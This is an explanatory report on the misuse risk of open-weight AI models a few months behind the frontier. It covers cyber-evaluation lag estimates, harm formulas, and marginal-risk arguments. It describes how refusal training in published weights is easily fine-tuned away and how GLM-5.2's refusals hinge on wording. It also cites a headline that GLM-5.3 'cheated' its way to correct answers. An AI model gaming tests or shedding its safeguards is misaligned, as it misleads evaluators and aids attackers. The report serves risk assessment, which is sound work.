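# Harm from open-weight AI models a generation behind the frontier

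## What is an open-weight model, and how far behind the frontier are such models?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download it and, with enough computing power, run and modify it. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic using the weights, and predicts the next fragment of text. Everything it can do, from answering a question to writing a program, depends on the weights. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog.

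A closed model never leaves its developer's computers. Users type into a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and every request passes through the developer's systems. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. So far, the models at the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, have also been closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of advanced models since 2023 and has consistently found closed models in the lead, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

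The best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Estimates of this lag for 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months, depending on who measured it and how. The length of the lag matters a good deal for judging what harm open-weight models could do.

Open weights differ somewhat from open source. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial and noncommercial use, but did not disclose the model's training data, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, attached a custom licence to the weights of its Kimi K3 model, TechInformed reported. The licence hardly affects the risk of harm, because a criminal with a private copy has no reason to obey it.

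### What a developer gives up

To limit misuse, a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the model's weights. The other safeguards operate outside the model, on the developer's servers. Classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content) can block an exchange. Staff can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban customers. When someone finds a way past the classifiers, the developer can fix them, and as a last resort it can withdraw the model.

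Publishing the weights removes that whole outer layer. A downloaded copy runs on hardware that the developer cannot see, and its owner can pass it on to others. AISI describes the loss as permanent, because nothing the developer decides later affects the copies already in circulation. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who holds them can often undo it easily and at little cost. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, likewise says in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that a person who hosts a model can get around its refusals, however well they stand up to clever prompts.

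GLM-5.2's refusals are inconsistent even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI found that the model declined most of 30 overtly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and stated no criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI met no refusals on its offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on how a request is worded than on the work requested, which is roughly how CAISI interprets its own cyber findings.

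Publishing weights still has real benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a particular job, and count on it not changing over time. AISI's researchers rely on access to weights for some of their safety work. But because the provider cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, criminals can keep using it too.

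### Lag as a distance in time

Evaluators often measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier in months as well as in test points. The lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A model is "a generation behind" if it matches the frontier of roughly four to twelve months earlier. A lag of five months in June means that the best open-weight model in June can do what the best closed model could do in January. It does not predict when an open-weight model will match June's best closed model.

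AISI's July study shows how the lag is measured and how much it depends on the kind of test. The first test consisted of 70 separate, narrow cyber tasks, which involved finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four grades. Both closed models date from February 2026 and GLM-5.2 from June, so the lag on this test was four months.

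The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This put it level with Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months.

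DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, showed the same pattern more strongly. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks, but fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on the range must have been longer than seven months.

AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and therefore an interested party, leans towards a broader weakness, which is that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. Results outside security give him some support. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark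 of very long programming jobs, Digital Applied lists GLM-5.2 at 13.0 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 26.0, although Opus 4.8 is newer than the models GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests.

AISI's internal tests had found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months. The gap therefore narrowed, but the comparison is with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier as it stood before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar ones.

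### Other estimates, and why they differ

CAISI does not state GLM-5.2's lag in months, but it names the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembled, so the lag can be worked out from the two models' release dates. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It published an earlier estimate using the index in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cyber skills, from October 2026, for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

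| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks across several fields | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
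| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from statistical convention. For its 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times, recalculated the index each time, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch had instead required them to have a higher central score, the average lag would have been six months.

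Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates the difference. Its index score of 151.6 was above GPT-5's (150.0, August 2025) but below that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so on central scores it had not caught up with a model five months older. But its margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of closed models from early 2026, some of which the looser rule can count as matched. Epoch also reports an average gap of eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A six-month gap seems to fit Epoch's data better than a four-month one.

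CAISI builds its scale with item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91 per cent of the time. The method lets CAISI place models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests, though the placements can be no more reliable than the tests.

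The choice of tests probably explains more about why estimates of the lag differ than the statistics do. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 91.4 per cent to Opus 4.8's 90.9. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 60.7 and GPT-5.5 78.0. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on it. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which implies a lag of at most two months, since Opus 4.7 dates from April 2026. But on PortBench, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older still.

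Epoch AI cites evidence of the same tendency in open-weight models generally, and thinks it plausible that their developers tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. Its index relies on public results, so it may understate the gap. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, which few developers are likely to have prepared for.

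Limited elicitation, by contrast, can make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get the best performance out of a model, including the choice of prompt, tools, settings and number of attempts. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent higher with a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. People who hold the weights can keep looking for such gains and can retrain the model on the task they care about, so a score from release week is closer to a lower limit on the model's performance than an upper one.

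CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure the most they could do. The lag is therefore measured against versions of those models that ordinary customers never get.

#### Kimi K3 and the question of distillation

Evaluators declined to estimate how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lags behind the frontier. The two institutes tested it together in July 2026 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scores how far a model gets from reproducing a crash towards running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3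 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI caution that their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, and that Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. Stating the gap in months would also have hidden the most telling part of the result, which is the difference in ability between a model that never reaches code execution and one that often does.

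The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and poorly on these. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive-cyber requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of such work and would lag there in particular.

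The reasoning is sound, but it rests on an allegation, and GLM-5.2 does not fit it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 too may have been distilled, in its case from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the claim is unproven and that Z.ai did not respond to it. Yet CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall, whereas the theory predicts a longer lag on cyber. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, the lag will depend partly on what closed developers choose to sell, since copyists can collect few outputs from a model that only a few trusted customers can reach.

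#### Which dates to count from

The dates at both ends of the lag are less certain than a figure in months suggests. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Between launch and the release of its weights, each model was in practice closed. Measuring the lag to the launch instead of the weights release shortens it by up to half a month, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

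The best closed models may be further ahead than public rankings show. Developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Epoch can rank only models with enough public benchmark results, which it gives as a second reason its estimate of the gap may be too low.

GLM-5.3 shows why lag figures from different scales should not be compared directly. In September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The security company Irregular found that its results followed a progression that closed models had begun with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3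 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Epoch's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February 2026. But AISI and CAISI had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2 at the level of February 2026. The scales evidently disagree by some months, so the increase from AISI's four months in June to Epoch's six or seven for GLM-5.3 is not evidence that the gap has widened.

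A fair estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four months on short, well-defined tasks and by about seven months on long attacks that a model must carry out alone. The seven-month figure matters more for harm that depends on autonomy, but it is less certain.

### What a month is worth

A lag in months needs a rate of progress before it says anything about capability. One common yardstick is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Suppose that this length doubles every *D* months at the frontier. A model that lags by *L* months can then manage tasks shorter by a factor of

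2^(L/D).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^1.75, or about 3.4, times as long as an open-weight model seven months behind it can. If the closed model could complete 20-hour tasks, the open-weight model could complete tasks of about six hours. The factor would be 2 for a lag of four months and 5.7 for a lag of ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025.

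The result is sensitive to the assumed four-month doubling time. A seven-month lag would mean a factor of 5 if task length doubled every three months, and a factor of 2 if it doubled every seven. The formula also assumes that progress is smooth and that cyber skill grows at the same pace as skill at the tasks used to measure task length. After a jump like the one in April 2026, a lag of the same number of months can mean a much larger difference in capability. A factor of 3.4 in task length also does not mean 3.4 times less harm, because many harmful tasks are short.

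### Running costs and hardware

Open-weight models are cheaper to run, some of them much cheaper. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the costs of pairs of models on narrow tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12; Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs on the range for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help only if a single run has some chance of success.

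These are prices for the developers' own hosted services, where Z.ai or DeepSeek could monitor a customer just as OpenAI can. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere and notes that real costs may vary. Someone who wants no oversight at all has to buy or rent the hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 compressed to 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, after checking that the compression did no significant damage to its scores. At that size, the model's 753 billion weights fill about 750 gigabytes of memory. CAISI used Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of them, while a top gaming card holds around 32. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent such machines by the hour, but the model will not run on a home computer at any useful speed.

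This creates a second lag, between the best model anyone can download and the best an ordinary person can run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. That is still its latest estimate for home hardware, but its 2026 index scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes about 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

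Epoch AI scores the small model at 144.9. Closed frontier models passed that level ten to fourteen months earlier, between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (142.8) and its o3 in April 2025 (147.3). Large open-weight models had passed it by July 2025, when Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B reached 145.8, so a model that runs on consumer hardware took at least seven months longer to get there. The margin of error on the small model's score is wide, from 141.0 to 151.4, and the heavier compression needed to run it on a home graphics card may reduce its accuracy. A reasonable working estimate is that models that run on a gaming computer are about a year behind the frontier, give or take a few months.

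## How can an older model do more harm than a newer one?

A newer model can do more than an older one, so it is natural to suppose that it is also more dangerous. But the harm a model does also depends on how many people can misuse it. An open-weight model from last year is available to everyone whom the developer of a closed model would refuse, block or ban. A short formula keeps these influences apart:

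expected harm = N × a × s × d

Here N is the number of people or groups who want to cause a particular kind of harm in a given year, a is the share of them who get usable access to the model, s is the chance that someone with access succeeds against that year's defences, and d is the average damage per success. The result is a long-run average, and the harm in any one year could be far above or below it.

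### The four factors

The number of would-be attackers is probably similar for both models, though some people will try things with a private copy that they would not risk through an account in their own name. The attackers' skills and resources matter at least as much as their number. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) wants evaluators to describe the attacker by six attributes before they test a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. The same model might greatly help a trained biologist with a laboratory and not help someone with no laboratory experience, so any single value of s is an average over very different people.

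The two models differ most in access, though a determined user may still get past a closed model's safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating closed release as safe in itself, citing research in which fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) weakened the safeguards of closed models too.

With open weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguards for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with the resources of an AI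 developer. They stress that the tiers interact, because a professional team can strip a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. (The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai.)

A model stripped of its safeguards can still be hard to run. The largest models need so much hardware and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of their misuse. Other attackers can rent machines, but a company that specialises in hosting AI models knows which models its customers use and may be able to monitor them. Usable access therefore approaches 100 per cent only for small models, which are about a year behind the frontier.

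A newer model is more likely to succeed because it is more capable, but it loses part of that advantage if the developer cuts the attacker off halfway through the job. Someone with a private copy of an older model can also keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A chance of one in a thousand becomes nearly 10 per cent after 100 attempts. In practice attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. Repetition also suits some crimes better than others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, notes that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone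 trying to stay undetected on a live system.

The damage from each successful attack may be the same for the older and newer models or very different. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email loses the same amount whichever model wrote it. A break-in to a company's network does more damage the further the intruder gets, and on AISI's simulated networks the open-weight models stalled earlier than the best closed ones.

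### An invented example

Suppose that 10,000 people want to use AI to commit a crime (all the numbers in this example are invented). Only 2 per cent of them get past the frontier model's controls, and 10 per cent of those succeed, which makes 20 crimes. All 10,000 can use the older model, and 3 per cent succeed, which makes 300. The older model leads to 15 times as many crimes, even though each person who uses it is less than a third as likely to succeed as someone who gets past the frontier model's controls.

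| Case | People with access | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded frontier model | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Unguarded older model | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Unguarded older model, better defences | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Unguarded frontier model | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The last row shows that the frontier model would do more harm than the older model if someone published its weights, so age itself does not make a model more harmful. The older model does more harm than the guarded frontier model only because its lack of controls outweighs its weakness.

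How weak would the older model have to be for the two to cause equal harm? If damage per success is the same, the numbers of successes must match:

10,000 × 1 × s = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10, so s = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

The frontier model's controls keep out 49 people in every 50, so the older model can be one-fiftieth as effective and still do as much harm. This break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can run the older model. If only one person in ten could, the older model would lead to 30 successes instead of 300, and its break-even success rate would rise to 2 per cent.

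If defences improve until the older model succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time, it leads to 10 successes, half as many as the frontier model. This assumes that the new defences do nothing against the frontier model, which is unlikely. If they also halved its success rate to 5 per cent, both models would lead to 10 successes.

The 200 people who get past the controls are probably more skilled than the other 9,800. Some of their 10 per cent success rate would then be due to their skill and not to the model, and they might do nearly as well with the older one. They are also among the 10,000 people who can use the older model, so adding the 20 crimes to the 300 would count some crimes twice.

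The example so far assumes that every success does the same damage. Suppose instead that an ordinary success costs $100,000, but one in 20 of the frontier model's successes leads to a $1 billion loss that the older model could not cause. The older model's 300 successes would then cost $30 million, while the frontier model's 20 would cost about $1 billion, nearly all of it from a single case.

Such losses could be much rarer and the frontier model would still do as much expected harm as the older one. The two are equal if about one frontier success in 700 ends in the billion-dollar loss, which at 20 successes a year means one such loss every 36 years or so. In a typical year without one, the older model would do $30 million of damage and the frontier model $2 million. Records of past misuse could therefore make the older model look worse even if the two were equally dangerous on average. This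 is a good reason to assess the number of crimes each model causes separately from the worst crime it could cause.

### Threshold harm and contested harm

Whether defences can reduce an older model's success rate as much as the example requires depends on the kind of harm. *Threshold harm* becomes possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, however good the newest models are. *Contested harm* depends on the capability of the attacker's model relative to the strength of the defence, so an unchanged model becomes less effective as defences improve. A published model's capability never falls, and fine-tuning may raise it.

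Sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case of threshold harm. Once a model can make a convincing fake picture of a real person, the victim cannot stop someone from making one. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will keep misusing models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Defenders can try to limit the spread of the pictures, for instance by coordinating takedowns across platforms, but they can do little about sharing on encrypted channels.

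Help with pathogens is mostly threshold harm too. A model that gives correct laboratory advice today will still give correct advice in five years, because the biology will not have changed. But an attacker needs more than advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that do not depend on any model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiling vaccines. These can lower both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, depending on how well governments and suppliers put them in place.

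Fraud involves both a capability threshold and a contest with defenders. Open-weight models have been able to write a plausible email for some time. To get the money, a fraudster must also get the email past a filter and the payment past a bank. Kapoor and colleagues note that existing filters detect targeted scam emails whether a person or a model wrote them. But many frauds depend on whether the victim believes the story, and people's judgement does not improve with each new model.

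Computer intrusion is the clearest example of a contested harm. An attack through a known flaw fails once the owner has installed the fix, and a defender with a better model may find the flaw first. But against a machine that nobody updates, R stays the same and the older model works as well as before. The same attack can therefore be a contested harm at a bank that updates its machines and behave like a threshold harm at a small clinic that doesn't.

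Persuasion is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, so an older model may already be good enough for a propagandist. But messages compete for limited attention, and a rival with a better model may win more of it. Persuasion probably behaves like threshold harm when someone deceives one isolated person, and like contested harm in a public campaign with active opponents.

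### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leaders

The invented example compared two fixed models, but real models and their costs keep changing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as AI becomes cheaper to train. A developer spends an amount i on computing power. The function f_h gives the number of operations that this money buys, and f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from those operations. Performance p is then

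p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model, so those who spend the most move further ahead.

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing power for AI halved about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing power needed for this kind of task every nine months. Together, these estimates imply that the cost halves every six and a half months. Over four years that is a fall of about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold fall in the ImageNet figures.

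Pilz and colleagues then follow a "Capability X" as it spreads. At first, nobody can train a model that has it. Then the largest investor can, followed by a company with a moderate budget and finally an individual. By that time, the largest investor has a considerably better model. If X is dangerous, the delay gives the largest investor time to notice the danger and warn others. How useful this adaptation buffer is depends on how long it lasts.

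Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Later in the paper, they drop that assumption and observe that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others no longer have to wait for training costs to fall and pay only to run the model. For open-weight models, the delay that matters for misuse is therefore the lag behind the frontier, plus any time it takes for the hardware needed to run them to become affordable.

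For threshold harm, the access effect is nearly all that matters. An abuser who can already make the pictures he wants does not need the leader's better model, and its existence does not stop him. For contested harm, the performance effect can help the victims if someone uses the better model to defend them.

The leaders' advantage may not last in every field. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, beyond which a better model brings little practical gain and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later progress hardly matters. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) goes further. It forecasts that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the best ones because each additional dollar of computing power buys less improvement.

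This is a serious challenge to any defence that relies on staying ahead, but the 2026 evidence only partly supports it. The gap narrowed in AISI's cyber tests, but that result leaves out the closed models' jumps in April. Leading developers have also kept raising their budgets and guarding their methods, and Pilz and colleagues expect both to widen the gap. Even a small lead can be worth a lot in a direct contest, and Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit.

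### When a leader's advantage protects other people

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, to respond to attacks automatically, or to detect disinformation. Even near a performance ceiling, these developers could run more copies of their models or run them faster.

A lead in AI does not help defenders if the problem has no good defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also cite research suggesting that attackers gain more than defenders as both sides invest in missile technology. In fields that favour the attacker this strongly, a lead of six months or even two years may not protect anyone.

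Where a defence exists, it has to reach the people who need it. Suppose, in the invented example, that new defences cut the older model's success rate from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but only at the share m of targets that install them. The average success rate is then

0.1m + 3(1 − m) per cent,

which falls below the break-even rate of 0.2 per cent only when m exceeds about 97 per cent. If 90 per cent of targets installed the defences, the average would be 0.39 per cent and the older model would still lead to 39 successes, nearly twice as many as the frontier model. Even this assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. If they can tell which targets are unprotected, the defences have to reach nearly everyone.

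Zhang is pessimistic about software for a related reason. Defenders have to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one, and defenders hesitate to install unreliable AI tools on the most important systems. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Tse and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because defenders can run and adapt open-weight models too. But they think the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

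A frontier developer's lead therefore protects other people only if a defence is possible, the developer makes it available in time, and nearly all the likely victims adopt it. A large software company may well meet these conditions for its own products, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably does not.

### What a release adds

The invented example counted 300 crimes with the older model, but some of those people would have succeeded without it. If 250 of them could have used a search engine, an existing hacking tool or a different model, the release adds only 50. This added part is the *marginal risk*. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing it, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

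1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or with a closed release.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

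They used these steps to grade seven published studies, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted scam emails, disinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven had incomplete analyses. Those six could still be right, but they could not show on their own that open-weight models had made these harms worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools, nobody had shown that criminals were using open-weight models for it, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate imagery. People had long made it with Photoshop, but once someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model on pictures of a particular person, others with no skill can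 produce such images in quantity, and several documented incidents had already harmed people.

The contrast fits the distinction between contested and threshold harm, but the low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. The rating rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are far more capable than any model Kapoor and colleagues could examine, so the rating needs new evidence, though the method is not outdated in the same way.

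The marginal risk framework has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, so it cannot settle whether to publish a model, and it covers only harms that someone has already thought of. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. An open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a world that has no AI, but almost none compared with a similar model released a month earlier.

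### When small steps add up

The most important objection to marginal risk follows from that last comparison. Suppose that each new open-weight model raises the risk of some harm by 10 per cent over the one before. Every developer in turn can truthfully report a small increase. After five releases, however, the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61,

or 61 per cent, and after eight it has more than doubled. The 10 per cent is invented, but five releases do not take long. Developers launched DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between April and August 2026.

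The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If defenders cut the risk by about 9 per cent between one release and the next, they would offset the increase and the risk would stay level. For threshold harm, the steps may not be equal. Four releases might add nothing and the fifth might cross the threshold, even if its test scores are only slightly better than the fourth's.

Bengio and colleagues accept the objection. They warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable, and that the effect of any one release is hard to estimate because it depends on so many other things. Wallace and colleagues reached a similar view, although they worked for a developer that had a release to justify. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, compared it with models already available, and judged its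 marginal risk small. They still urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because open-weight models could become dangerous over a series of releases without any single large jump.

A developer could still answer that holding its model back changes little, because a competitor will soon publish a similar one. That may be true for each developer, but if all of them reason this way, the total keeps rising and nobody is responsible for it. One remedy is to measure every release against the same fixed date as well as against the latest rival. The fifth model in the example would then show an increase of 61 per cent since the fixed date, as well as 10 per cent over the latest rival.

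Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend, and they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. But they also recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier. Lighter checks are reasonable for contested harm as long as defenders have the better models and use them, but they are a mistake for threshold harm, because a model well behind the frontier can still be capable enough to cause it.

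## What do cheap, mature weapons suggest about older AI models?

Much of the world's violence involves cheap, reliable weapons that many people own, and comparatively little involves the most advanced ones. This suggests that last year's AI models, which anyone can download, could do more total harm than the newest ones, which a few companies guard. In the formula for expected harm, older weapons have a large *a* (access), which can outweigh a small *d* (damage per success).

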